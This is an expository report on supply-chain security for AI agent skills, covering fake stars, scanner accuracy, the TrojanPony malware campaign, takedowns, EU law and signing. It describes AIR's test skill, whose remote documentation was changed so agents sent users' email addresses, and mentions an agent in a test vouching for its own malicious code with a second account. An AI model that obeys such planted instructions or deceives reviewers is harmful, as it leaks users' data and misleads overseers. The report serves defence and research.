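Skills can have many hidden dependencies. A skill called windows-95-web-designer listed three other skills and no packages, but it depended on 1,754 packages through those skills. Overall, more than 70% of the links to npm and PyPI packages that Jia and colleagues found came through another skill. Someone who avoids npm and PyPI but installs skills may therefore still receive packages from both.

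Jia and colleagues found that 58.7% of the skills shared a name with at least one other, and nearly all of these had different contents. An author who refers to a skill only by name may therefore lead an agent to the wrong one.

The researchers also looked for malicious skills that Koi, Snyk and Antiy had already reported. They connected 194 skills to those reports, about 0.014% of the 1.43 million. Of the 194, 26 (13.4%) were connected only through a dependency, although the paper at one point gives that percentage as a share of all skills. Snyk's share of skills with critical problems is also 13.4%, by coincidence.

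Even so, the connections show how malicious skills can survive removal from a registry. Jia and colleagues found copies of clawhub1, one of the skills that Snyk had reported, in an unrelated GitHub collection. Another skill still referred to postmark-mcp, the email tool whose developer had copied users' messages. The researchers notified the developers of the affected skills.

### One skill, many frameworks

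Anthropic introduced the SKILL.md format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard in December. Li, Wu and colleagues report that several dozen agent products have since adopted it. Vercel's *Introducing skills, the open agent skills ecosystem* lists 17 agents that its skill installer already supported, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenClaw, which is listed under its old name.

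An attacker can therefore write one skill and reach users of several frameworks. Users who switch from OpenClaw to Hermes Agent can still get ClawHub skills through Hermes Agent's own Skills Hub.

The harm still depends on where the agent runs. Li, Wu and colleagues note that the same skill runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's online service but can have the user's full local access in Claude Code, which now also offers optional isolation. The false prerequisites in ClawHavoc could work with almost any agent, because a person only had to believe the instructions and run a program. But rankaj, a fake weather skill in Koi's audit, was written to steal keys from a file in the old Clawdbot folder. It would have found nothing on a computer that had never run OpenClaw, but someone who had switched to another agent and kept the old folder could still have lost those keys.

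Plugins are less portable than skills. OpenClaw requires a manifest file written for its own plugin system, and code plugins must also state which OpenClaw interface they support. A malicious OpenClaw plugin therefore won't normally load in Hermes Agent. Some small OpenClaw-like agents can't run OpenClaw's skills unchanged either, which blocks some bad skills as well as good ones.

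## Stars, install counts and scan results as grounds for trust

Someone choosing an unfamiliar fork or skill usually sees a few numbers, such as stars and install counts, and perhaps a badge from a security scanner. These help only if the user knows what they measure and how easily someone can fake them.

| Signal | What it records | How someone can fake it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
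| Stars | GitHub accounts that bookmarked a repository | Buy them | Most people never remove a star |
| Forks | Copies that people made on GitHub | Create copies with automated accounts | The copies remain after people stop using them |
| Installs or downloads | Times that a computer fetched the software | Fetch it repeatedly with a script | Totals include old versions |
| Contributors | People named in the project's history | Copy another project's history | Names remain after people leave |
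| Scan badge | One scanner's verdict on particular files on a particular day | Have a harmless version scanned | The software, or something it relies on, changes |

### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub stars can be bought cheaply. devtake's *Inside GitHub's fake star economy* gives prices of $0.03 to $0.85 each, or $30 to $850 for 1,000. Accounts with a five-year history and some real projects sell for about $5,000 because they are harder to distinguish from ordinary users' accounts.

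The largest study of this trade is by He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*. They built a tool called StarScout and ran it on public records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024. It looks for two patterns:

- **Throwaway accounts**, which star one repository, do at most one other thing there on the same day, and then do nothing else.
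- **Accounts that act together**, in groups of at least 50 that star at least ten of the same repositories. Each repository has to receive 25 or more of the group's stars within 30 days.

StarScout found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. Some real users match its patterns by chance, and fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only repositories where more than 10% of all stars looked fake and at least one month had more than 50 suspected fake stars, making up over half of that month's new stars. That left 3.81 million suspected fake stars from 301,000 accounts across 18,617 repositories, an average of about 205 per repository.

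Nobody has a full list of who bought stars, so the researchers tested StarScout indirectly. StarScout flagged 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, 90% of all the repositories it had flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. This is good evidence that most of the flags were correct, though the researchers warn that it isn't enough to justify punishing any particular account.

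Judging by their names, most of the deleted repositories posed as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots and probably spread malware. Among the repositories still online, AI projects were the largest group after spam and phishing.

Fake stars made up no more than about 1% of new GitHub stars in any month. But in July 2024, about one in six repositories that received at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign. A small project needs few stars to look established, so fake stars can mislead its users even if they are rare across GitHub.

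### Telling fake stars from real excitement

Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, looked for unusual stars on 15 toolkits for building agents, up to March 2026. They did not include OpenClaw. They flagged a star if at least two of three things were true: the account was no more than a week old, its profile was empty, or the star arrived in an hour when the project gained 50 or more.

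The researchers flagged 27.7% of the stars on Langflow, 16.8% on AutoGPT, 5.9% on OpenAI's toolkit and less than 5% on each of the other 12 projects. They don't claim that anyone bought these stars, since publicity can also cause a burst of stars. AutoGPT gained 111,967 stars in one month after demonstrations of it spread on social media, and about 61% of all its stars arrived in hours busy enough to count as suspicious.

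OpenClaw would have had the same problem. It gained 60,000 stars in four days, an average of 625 an hour, which is more than 12 times the threshold. Under these rules, a real user with an empty profile who starred it that week would probably have counted as anomalous. A high percentage of flagged stars is therefore a reason to look more closely at a project, but not proof of fraud.

### Whether fake popularity attracts users

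Fake stars may be less persuasive than their price suggests. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested this in 2023 with 622 new Python packages. They chose 100 packages at random, asked people they knew to star the repositories, and bought another 50 stars for each of 25 of those. The typical repository gained 19 stars from acquaintances alone, or 69 with the bought ones. Shen and Sood found no effect on downloads, forks or other activity over the next three months.

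The researchers also used a script to raise the download counts of other packages from about 20 to 100, and again detected no effect on later downloads.

Hao He and colleagues found that fake stars helped slightly for less than two months and then became a liability. Only 78 of their 18,617 repositories reached GitHub's Trending page.

These results are reassuring about small purchases by unknown projects, but they don't rule out harm. Shen and Sood point out that their experiments could not detect adoption of a malicious package by just one organisation, which might be all an attacker needs. Their largest dose was also tiny compared with the 61,500 stars that the fake "Clawbot" site borrowed from the real project.

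### Forks, installs and contributors

A high fork count adds little reason to trust a repository that already has many stars, because the same people can fake both. He and colleagues found that about 7.5% of the accounts in the fake-star campaigns they studied mostly starred and forked repositories, and they believe that some merchants sell stars and forks together.

Install counts are also easy to inflate. Shen and Sood multiplied a package's downloads by five using only a script. Counts can mislead even when nobody manipulates them. With the Paperclip skills, for example, one person installing a set raised several counters.

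Contributor counts seem more reliable than star counts, because writing useful code takes work. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing projects by the number of contributors per 1,000 stars. LangChain has 41, AutoGPT about nine and Langflow fewer than five. This ratio is a sensible way to compare established projects, but it would be a bad way to detect look-alikes, because a copy can keep the original's list of contributors. A new copy with ten stars and 100 inherited contributors would score 10,000.

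Discussions are harder to copy, because bug reports, comments and proposed changes are stored on GitHub rather than in the project's own history. He and colleagues found little of this activity in repositories with fake-star campaigns. But their data end in 2024, and language models have since made convincing conversations much easier to produce. In the AI Security Institute's test, the agent used a second account to vouch for its own malicious code. Users should give more weight to discussions that include people with a known connection to the original project.

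### AIR's test skill

In June 2026, the security company AIR reported an experiment with a skill that had clean scan results and displayed stars given to a larger collection. According to The Hacker News, AIR created a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to design web pages with Google's Stitch tool, and got it accepted into a public collection that had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. Its listing then showed the whole collection's stars, although most of the people who gave them could never have seen the skill. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

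The skill passed every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones used by skills.sh. Its files were harmless, but they referred agents to documentation on a website that AIR controlled. After people installed the skill, AIR changed that documentation so that agents would send AIR their users' email addresses. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The skill did nothing else, but a criminal could have used the same access to steal files or keys.

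Approval applies only to what the reviewer examined at the time. As with Moltbook's skill, scanning the installed files again would not have revealed the change. A reviewer would have had to notice that the skill depended on an outside page and ask who controlled it.

AIR has a commercial interest in the result. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* notes that the company is launching a managed marketplace for skills and promotes it in the same report. *Partnering with Air*, an announcement by AIR's investor Sequoia Capital, describes the company's business as "software supply chain defenses for AI".

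Readers can check some of AIR's account against public records. The press reports don't name the collection, but skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) lists a skill with the same name and purpose in the wshobson/agents collection, which has 37,600 stars. The skill first appeared there on 2 May.

The scan results are public too. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026) rated a skill of that name safe on 23 April. The scanner detected the outside documentation but described AIR's look-alike address as the vendor's own. Gen Agent Trust Hub passed the skill again on 2 May, when the skill joined the collection. Tessl's *brand-landingpage*, a page on another registry, shows an undated clean result from Snyk.

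The number of agents is much harder to confirm. skills.sh shows 27,500 installs, which is close to AIR's figure of 26,000 agents but measures something different. It may include installs by people who added the whole collection and never used this skill, as well as installs made after the experiment. Only AIR has the data behind its figure and its claim about corporate accounts. The experiment still shows the method worked, even if the true number is far lower.

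### Why scanners disagree

ClawHub has a similar page-design skill, *Brand Frontend*, which nobody has linked to AIR. All 64 security products that VirusTotal consulted rated it clean, while NVIDIA's scanner listed seven concerns of low or medium severity. ClawHub's own scanner had rated it "suspicious" on 19 April.

These verdicts don't necessarily conflict. VirusTotal mainly looks for known malware and found none. The other two scanners flagged the skill because it could install software without asking first, which a careless author might allow with no bad intent. The report from ClawHub's scanner also included advice to check where that software came from before installing it. The same advice would have helped with AIR's skill, so the details of a scan can be more useful than the badge.

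The Next Web cites research in which seven scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of the skills that any of them flagged. On skills.sh, Vercel removes a skill only if it fails the audits of all three partners. Three scanners will agree more often than seven, but this rule may still leave many malicious skills online.

The security company Trail of Bits also found several public scanners unreliable, according to VPN Central.

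### How accurate the scanners are

A scanner can miss a malicious skill or flag a harmless one. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in *MalSkillBench*, using 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular skills from ClawHub that they assumed were harmless. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from real attacks and 27 from other scanners' test files. The researchers generated the other 3,214 with a language model and checked in an isolated environment that each one behaved as intended.

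Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, used a smaller test of 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, all from real registries. They built their own detector, MalSkills, which traces how a skill's instructions, settings and code work together. For example, it can connect a script that reads a password file with a setting that sends data to an outside server. The table shows the main results:

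| Scanner | Test | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | Guo and colleagues | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | Guo and colleagues | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Guo and colleagues | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Guo and colleagues | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Guo and colleagues | 21.6% | 0.1% |
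| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | Wang and colleagues | 96% | 23% |
| MalSkills | Wang and colleagues | 92% | 5% |

Scanners that use a language model to read the whole skill catch more attacks, but they also flag many harmless skills that install programs or ask for keys. VirusTotal almost never raised a false alarm in Guo and colleagues' sample, partly because the harmless skills came from ClawHub, which already screens skills with VirusTotal. Any harmless skills that VirusTotal wrongly flagged were therefore unlikely to be in the sample.

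Four other public tools did worse in Wang and colleagues' test. The weakest found four of the 100 malicious skills and flagged 25 harmless ones. MalSkills' results also depend on the language model it uses. The table shows its results with GPT-5.3-Codex, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it caught 70% of the malicious skills and flagged 14% of the harmless ones. These models are no longer the best available, so current ones might do better.

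### What false alarms mean for a large registry

Most skills are harmless, so even a fairly low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. Guo and colleagues put ClawHub's size at more than 64,000 skills. Suppose that 1% of 64,000 are malicious, which is within the wide range of published estimates. That makes 640 malicious skills and 63,360 harmless ones. With the Sentry scanner's results from the table, a full scan would give:

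Malicious skills detected: 640 × 98.4% ≈ 630

Harmless skills flagged: 63,360 × 23.4% ≈ 14,800

Share of flagged skills that are malicious: 630 / (630 + 14,800) ≈ 4%

About 24 of every 25 warnings would be false. At five minutes per flagged skill, a person would need nearly 1,300 hours to review them all. Blocking every flagged skill would remove almost a quarter of the registry's harmless skills, but if the registry only displayed warnings, users would learn to ignore them.

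A pass would be much more informative, because only ten of the roughly 48,500 skills that passed would be malicious, or about one in 5,000. But this assumes that attackers don't do what AIR did and design their skills to pass.

The calculation probably overstates the number of false alarms. Guo and colleagues tested popular skills, which may do more suspicious-looking things than the average skill. When Wang and colleagues ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven registries, it flagged only 620, and they confirmed 400 of those as malicious. At its 5% false alarm rate, MalSkills would have raised about 7,500 false alarms instead of 220. On ClawHub, they confirmed 230 of 252 flagged skills. The registries had not yet confirmed these findings, and nobody knows how many malicious skills MalSkills missed.

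### What scanners catch

Scanners are still worth using, because many attackers are careless or repeat themselves. Of the 703 real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected, 86% included instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, and two accounts published 81% of them. On these real skills alone, Cisco's scanner detected 98.2%, VirusTotal 87.9% and Snyk's scanner 77.2%.

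VirusTotal and Snyk did far better here than in the full test, where most of the malicious skills were artificial and used a wider range of methods. Real attacks are the better guide to what scanners can catch today. But the researchers found many of the real malicious skills through public reports, so security companies had time to learn to recognise them. Detection rates may have been much lower on the day each skill appeared.

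VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the real skills that delivered malware, but only three of the 33 designed mainly to steal credentials. A VirusTotal detection is therefore a serious warning, but a clean result gives little reassurance about a skill that asks for a password or key.

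## Finding and removing malicious copies

A malicious skill that passes every scan stays available until somebody recognises and reports it. The registry then has to remove the listing, GitHub has to remove the source repository, and someone has to warn users, who must clean their computers and replace their keys. Quick removal mainly protects people who haven't installed the skill yet, and it often leaves other public copies online.

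### TrojanPony

On 26 November 2026, AIR, the company behind the brand-landingpage experiment, reported a campaign it calls TrojanPony. According to iFynx's *TrojanPony* (2026), the attacker first published fake versions of popular coding-agent skills, under names such as "ponytail-improved", between 26 July and 1 August, so the fakes had been public for almost four months when AIR reported the campaign.

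Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that the copies worked like the originals but also installed MopsStealer, a Windows program that downloads further malware, including an infostealer. Faisal (2026) adds in *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills* that five of the attacker's repositories reached GitHub's Trending page with 2,482 stars between them. AIR suspects that the attacker bought many of the stars or used stolen accounts, but has not confirmed this.

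In November, the attacker also began using fake AI apps and a supposed PC version of the game GTA VI. The attacker then used a stolen GitHub token to add the malware to 20 of one developer's genuine repositories. One of these, learning-cmake, had about 3,300 stars, according to ThreatRoundup.

The account that published the fake skills had disappeared by the time AIR reported them. It is unclear whether GitHub removed it or the attacker deleted it. AIR still found the malware in 487 public repositories, which iFynx breaks down as follows:

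| Repositories still carrying the malware on 26 November | Number |
|---|---|
| Forks of the fake skills | 413 |
| Forks of the fake game, made by automated accounts | 50 |
| Genuine repositories of one developer | 20 |
| Fake AI apps | 3 |
| The fake game | 1 |

Forks of the fake skills made up 85% of the total. These numbers don't measure how many people the attacker harmed, and Faisal reports that the number of infected computers is unknown.

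The fake ponytail skill was still on skills.sh on 29 November, three days after AIR's report. Zahn found that its page had an installation command and showed that the skill had passed checks by Gen, Socket and Snyk. Because it had passed all three, it would have stayed up unless someone at Vercel intervened. The command may no longer have worked, since skills.sh normally relies on files in the author's GitHub repository. Neither GitHub nor Vercel appears to have responded publicly to AIR's findings.

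The malware may also be much more widespread than AIR's count suggests. On 7 December, Baskin (2026) published a larger survey for Socket, *Over 3,500 GitHub Repositories Distribute Mops Stealer Through Fake Software Downloads*. The name Mops Stealer suggests that this is the same malware, but it doesn't prove that one attacker created all the repositories.

### Why deleting the original leaves its forks

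GitHub keeps a project and its forks in a network, but each fork belongs to the account that made it. GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?* explains that when someone deletes a public repository, the oldest active public fork becomes the new upstream for the other forks. Deleting a malicious original can therefore leave a fork with the same malware in its place.

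This rule helps honest projects and makes rescue forks possible. Without it, a maintainer who lost interest or fell out with contributors could delete everyone else's work along with their own.

Deleting a fork may not remove all of its code. A repository and its forks share data, and GitHub warns that contributions from a deleted fork can remain accessible. A direct link to a particular version may therefore still work after the fork's page is gone.

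GitHub could delete every fork of a malicious repository, but some might be harmless. A user may have forked the repository before the attacker added the malware, or may have removed the malware from their fork. Copyright complaints raise a similar problem. GitHub normally disables only the repositories named in a complaint, but if a repository and its forks number more than 100, the complainant can ask GitHub to disable them all after checking enough forks to believe that most infringe. For malware, GitHub could look for the harmful file in each fork and notify the fork's owner before or after removing the file.

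The 20 hijacked repositories need different treatment, because deleting them would destroy a developer's genuine work. The developer has to remove the malicious changes and revoke the stolen token, since the attacker could use a valid token to put the malware back. The developer also has to replace any other secrets the attacker may have copied. ThreatRoundup reports that the attacker had added an automated process that sent such secrets to a Telegram chat.

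### Finding copies that are not forks

Investigators can follow the links between forks, but an attacker can also upload a copy as a new, unconnected repository. In *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware* (2026), Orchid describes how hard such copies are to count. After finding two by chance, Orchid searched public records of GitHub activity for others that followed the same pattern.

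The first search found only 14 copies. Orchid had assumed that the attackers updated every copy several times a day, but a manual check showed that some went almost a day without a change. A broader search found 40,000 candidates, and 10,000 of them matched the pattern. Some of those matches had been online for more than a year.

mrveiss had a similar problem with fake copies of book-to-skill. GitHub removed one malicious imitation, but a different person had made another. GitHub offers the public no way to search for a file by its hash, and it doesn't index the contents of compressed archives. The second imitation was also too new and obscure to appear in code search, so mrveiss could find it only by comparing repositories one by one. It had no stars or forks, but its owner had also built a convincing website with a download button, so a visitor might never have seen the repository.

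GitHub's own staff are in a better position to search, because they can examine data that outsiders can't. But they also have to handle reports from a very large site, and the time they take varies:

| Malicious copy | Time from report to removal | What was still online or came back |
|---|---|---|
| Fake OpenClaw installers, February 2026 | Less than eight hours | A near-identical installer, by the next day |
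| First fake book-to-skill, August 2026 | Six days | Another person's imitation, for at least three more weeks |
| Orchid's two repositories | About six weeks | Thousands of similar ones |

These are only three cases, and the people who reported them differed. Huntress, an established security company, got the fastest response, while Orchid heard nothing for the first two weeks. The quality of the evidence may have mattered, or GitHub may have found the installers easier to confirm as malicious.

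A campaign can also continue after someone successfully reports one of its repositories. Netskope told GitHub about the fake OpenClaw Docker repository in March, but Codekeeper reports that some of the campaign's repositories remained active. Trend Micro found another campaign that had uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to both ClawHub and SkillsMP, so removing them from one registry would have left the copies on the other.

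### Why the agent keeps its copy

Installing a skill copies a folder to the user's computer. The agent loads the skill from that folder and doesn't need the registry's permission, so the skill keeps working after the registry removes its listing.

Deleting the folder stops the agent from using the skill but may not remove the malware. A separate malicious file in the fake skill first sets Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, to skip certain folders. MopsStealer then installs itself elsewhere on the computer and creates scheduled tasks that restart it after a reboot. A user who deletes the skill and gets a clean Defender scan could therefore still have an infected computer.

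For this reason, AIR recommends a more thorough response for anyone who ran one of the fakes:

1. Reinstall Windows.
2. Use a clean device to replace every password, key and token that was stored or used on the infected computer, starting with GitHub tokens.
3. Check GitHub's security log for code changes and automated processes that nobody in the household or company created.

Users should reinstall Windows before entering new passwords on an infected computer, because malware that is still running can steal a password as soon as the user types it. Users who can't reinstall immediately can still revoke the old keys from a clean device, and should keep the new keys off the infected computer.

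The table shows how far each response reaches:

| Response | New downloads | Other public copies | Copies on users' computers | Stolen keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The registry hides the listing | Reduced, because direct links may still work | Unaffected | Unaffected | Still valid |
| GitHub deletes the source repository | Stopped from that address | Unaffected | Unaffected | Still valid |
| Researchers publish a list of harmful files | Blocked by tools that use the list | Easier to find | Found if someone checks | Still valid |
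| A provider shuts down the attacker's server | Still possible | May do less harm | May do less harm | Still valid |
| The user reinstalls the system | Still possible | Unaffected | Removed from that computer | Still valid |
| The user revokes the keys | Still possible | Unaffected | Still present | Useless to the thief |

Shutting down the attacker's servers is the only one of these steps that affects every copy at once. It would have been especially useful against MopsStealer, which downloads its infostealer from a server. But ThreatRoundup reports that the malware had 64 backup addresses, and that the newest main address and at least one backup still worked on 26 November.

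### Recall tools in npm, PyPI and skill registries

Package registries have more experience with malicious uploads than skill registries do. npm removes the affected versions, and if a whole package is malicious, it usually puts a harmless placeholder under the same name. The placeholder prevents another attacker from registering the name and reaching people whose projects still depend on it.

PyPI can quarantine a project, as it did with MemoryOS in September. Installers can't download a quarantined project and its owner can't change it, but PyPI's administrators can restore it if the malware report was wrong, so they can act before they finish investigating. PyPI also lets maintainers "yank" a faulty release, which makes installers skip it unless the user has pinned that exact version. Yanking is a poor response to malware because those users can still install it.

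Public advisories that software can read also cover both registries. GitHub publishes advisories about malicious npm packages, and the command npm audit checks a project's dependencies against them. OSV includes advisories for both registries. An automated check can find a malicious package months after installation, even if the package's page no longer exists.

These checks may not cover agent users. Many people install agents globally, for use anywhere on the computer instead of in one project, and npm audit doesn't check global installations. It also isn't designed to check skill folders.

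| | npm | PyPI | ClawHub | skills.sh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping new installations | Removal and a placeholder | Quarantine or deletion | Hiding the listing and banning the publisher | Hiding or removing the listing, although the files stay on GitHub |
| Advisories for automated checks | GitHub's database and OSV | OSV | No comparable system known | No comparable system known |
| Deleting installed copies remotely | No | No | No such tool known | No such tool known |
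| Telling each past installer | No | No | No such notice known | No such notice known |

npm and PyPI can't contact everyone who downloaded a package, because people can download without an account. They also can't remove copies that companies keep on their own servers. GitHub knows more about forks, since each one belongs to an account. It could therefore notify the owners of the 413 forks from TrojanPony, although this would miss people who only installed the skill.

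Forced removal is possible, as when Google disabled The Great Suspender in users' browsers without waiting for them to read a warning. An agent could refuse to load skills on a signed list of known malware. But whoever controlled the list could also disable legitimate skills, by mistake or on purpose. A reasonable compromise would be for the agent to block the skill and explain why, while letting the user appeal or override the decision.

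### Warnings that miss people who have switched

A warning in an agent or its registry can miss people who have switched to another agent. Suppose someone installs a skill in OpenClaw, imports it into Hermes Agent, and stops using OpenClaw. If ClawHub later identifies the skill as malicious, a notice inside OpenClaw would not reach this user. Hermes Agent might not recognise it as the flagged skill either, because imported skills may have no record of their source.

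The user might also check the wrong place. AIR's warning signs for TrojanPony include unexpected program files in the folders where Claude Code keeps its skills and plugins. A copy imported into another agent would be in a different folder, and older copies could remain in backups. Someone who has switched agents needs to search all of these places, preferably for the harmful files themselves rather than by folder name, because folders are easy to rename.

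AIR published a list of such files and the affected repositories, the nearest thing to a recall notice in this case. The list is useful whichever agent the user has now, but only if the user knows about it or a security program uses it. iFynx reports that nobody had submitted any of the malicious library files to VirusTotal by 26 November, so tools that relied on its past results could not have recognised them by then.

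Users can make later warnings more useful by recording each skill's original address, version and installation date, and by taking that record with them when they switch. Agent developers could help by preserving this information during imports and checking it against a shared list of malicious skills rather than a single registry's list.

### Who is answerable under the Cyber Resilience Act

Nobody has publicly identified the attacker responsible for TrojanPony. The developers of the genuine skills didn't create the malware and can't delete another person's repository. Users therefore depend mostly on GitHub, Vercel and security companies, which have different legal duties from software developers.

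In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software. It distinguishes between several roles:

| Role | Who has it | Duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A person or company that supplies a product commercially in the EU under its own name | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026; meet the main security requirements from 11 December 2027 |
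| Open-source software steward | An organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use | Have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some problems |
| Unpaid maintainer | A person who publishes open-source software outside any commercial activity | None |
| Code host or registry | A service that only hosts other people's open-source software | None merely for hosting it |

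Software can be commercial even if it is free to download, such as when a company gives away an agent to sell another service through it. But a volunteer doesn't become a manufacturer just by accepting donations if they don't intend to make a profit. A company that sells a product based on someone else's fork is responsible for its own product and can't pass that responsibility to the unpaid developer.

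The OpenClaw Foundation looks like a steward, since it employs people to support open-source software that companies use in their products. The Act exempts stewards from its fines and gives them narrower reporting duties, which apply only from 11 December 2027, along with most of the Act.

Since September, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. For an exploited flaw, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or another protective measure becoming available. Severe incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification.

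Manufacturers also have to inform affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. This comes closer to a recall notice than anything npm or PyPI offers. The requirement covers products already on the market, including agents released before September.

The difference between a hijacked release and a look-alike matters here because the Act treats malicious code in a manufacturer's release channel as an example of a severe incident. Attackers put malware into MemTensor's genuine packages on 23 September, 12 days after the Act's reporting duties began. If MemTensor counts as the manufacturer of a commercial product in the EU, it would have had to report the attack and inform users.

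TrojanPony's fake skills came from a stranger and didn't change the originals, so the original developers had no incident in their own products to report, even if they were manufacturers. The person behind the fakes might in principle have duties under the Act, but someone who distributes an infostealer is unlikely to notify ENISA or the victims.

GitHub and Vercel have duties under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. Hosting services in the EU must provide a way to report illegal content, which can include malware, and deal with reports in a timely manner, though the law sets no general deadline in hours or days. The law also requires online marketplaces to tell recent buyers that a product was illegal if the marketplace has their contact details, but that rule concerns purchases from traders and probably doesn't cover people who download a free skill.

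## Signatures, build records and pinned versions

A user who has recorded a skill's address and version can check later whether anyone has reported it. Before the software runs, other tools can compare a file with an earlier copy, link it to whoever signed it, or record how a server built it. Developers made most of these tools for packages, and only some work for skills so far.

### Content hashes and pinning

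A content hash is a file's fingerprint, and with a modern hash function it is impractical to make a different file with the same hash. To check a download, the user needs the expected hash from a trustworthy source. If the hash is on the same page as the download, an attacker who controls the page can change both.

Pinning fixes a dependency to one exact version or hash. Package managers such as npm record the version and hash in a lockfile and reject any file that doesn't match. Pinning to a hash is safer than pinning to a version label, because anyone who controls a GitHub repository can move its labels to different code.

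A pin protects against later changes. People who pinned one of the Paperclip copies during its six clean days on skills.sh would have kept harmless files. But a pin can't show that the first copy was good, so someone who pins a malicious skill will keep getting it.

A pin also covers only the files it includes. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al.) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a skill's script used an outside package without fixing its version. A harmful version of that package could appear later and run without any change to the skill. AIR's test skill had a similar weakness. When AIR changed the outside documentation, the skill's files and their hash stayed the same. AIR later scanned 142,836 published skills and found 17,822 (12.5%) that relied on outside instructions somebody could change. Those skills had 6.7 million installs.

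Skills are harder to pin than packages because people often pass them on as plain copies. Jia and colleagues cite a complaint from the Claude Code community that such copies lose their original repository, path and version. They recommend that skill developers keep lockfile-like records.

### Signatures and Sigstore

A developer signs software with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not who that person is, whether they stole the key, or whether the file is safe. The user also has to get the right public key, which brings back the problem of first contact.

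Many developers found signing keys hard to manage. For years PyPI accepted signatures made with PGP, an older signing system, but it reported that neither it nor its users could verify many of them (PyPI, 2024). Its newer system verifies attestations at upload and rejects any that fail.

Sigstore, a free signing service, lets developers use an identity they already have instead of a long-lived key:

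1. The developer, or the project's automated release process, proves its identity through a provider such as GitHub.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary key and expires within minutes.
3. The developer or process signs the file with that key.
4. Sigstore adds an entry to a public log, which anyone can search and nobody can secretly rewrite.
5. The user's software checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, and compares the signer with the identity the user expects.

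Look-alikes can pass every check except the comparison in step 5. Sigstore can confirm that an account called "bob" signed a file, but the user has to know whether Bob was the right person to sign it.

PyPI projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool produce these attestations by default, and Sigstore notes that their maintainers have no keys to manage. Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that the attestations also helped investigators trace malicious activity after the Python package Ultralytics was compromised.

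### Trusted publishing on npm and PyPI

Trusted publishing lets a registry accept releases from one chosen automated process without a stored token. According to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), npm has offered this to everyone since July 2025 and automatically attaches a record of where the package came from.

The registry still can't verify that the process built the file from the public source code, as the fake Paperclip package on PyPI showed. It also can't detect whether an intruder has altered the process, as one did at MemTensor.

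The OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* listed other problems. Some packages still accepted old tokens, an attacker who took over an account could turn off trusted publishing, and people with hundreds of packages had to set up each one by hand. The foundation, which supports major JavaScript projects, did not consider the system ready for critical projects.

GitHub has since addressed some of these complaints. Maintainers have been able to configure packages in bulk since February 2026. *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (GitHub, 2026) describes a queue in which a release waits until a maintainer approves it, preferably from a trusted device. *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (GitHub, September 2026) adds that nobody can approve a queued release before a malware scan finishes. An attacker who hijacks a release process would also need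 the maintainer's approval, though a dishonest maintainer could approve their own malware.

Adoption is growing but still partial. PyPI (2025) counted more than 50,000 projects that used trusted publishing, which accounted for over 20% of the year's uploads. Only 17% of uploads had an attestation. PyPI received more than 3.9 million new files that year, so the number without one was roughly:

3.9 million × 83% ≈ 3.2 million

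A user who refused every file without an attestation would therefore have had to do without most new releases.

### SLSA's build and source levels

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry standard for describing how well a project protects its software. SLSA has these levels for the build, the step that turns source code into a finished package:

| Build level | Requirement | Main protection |
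|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how the build happened | Against mistakes |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build service | Against tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build service | Against tampering during the build |

The difference between levels 2 and 3 mattered in the campaign of 11 May 2026 that also reached Mistral's Python package. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the campaign began at TanStack, a maker of JavaScript tools, when attackers put malicious code into a file store shared by several automated processes. TanStack's genuine release process loaded that code, which took the process's temporary credential and published 84 malicious files across 42 packages. GitHub had said that such credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused" when it launched trusted publishing on npm.

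The malicious packages had valid attestations with the correct repository, build service and release process, so a user who checked all three against the expected values would have found nothing wrong. Some reports claimed the attestations met SLSA level 3, but according to SLSA, npm's built-in attestations meet only level 2. A level 3 build service must prevent one build from planting files in another, which would have blocked this attack.

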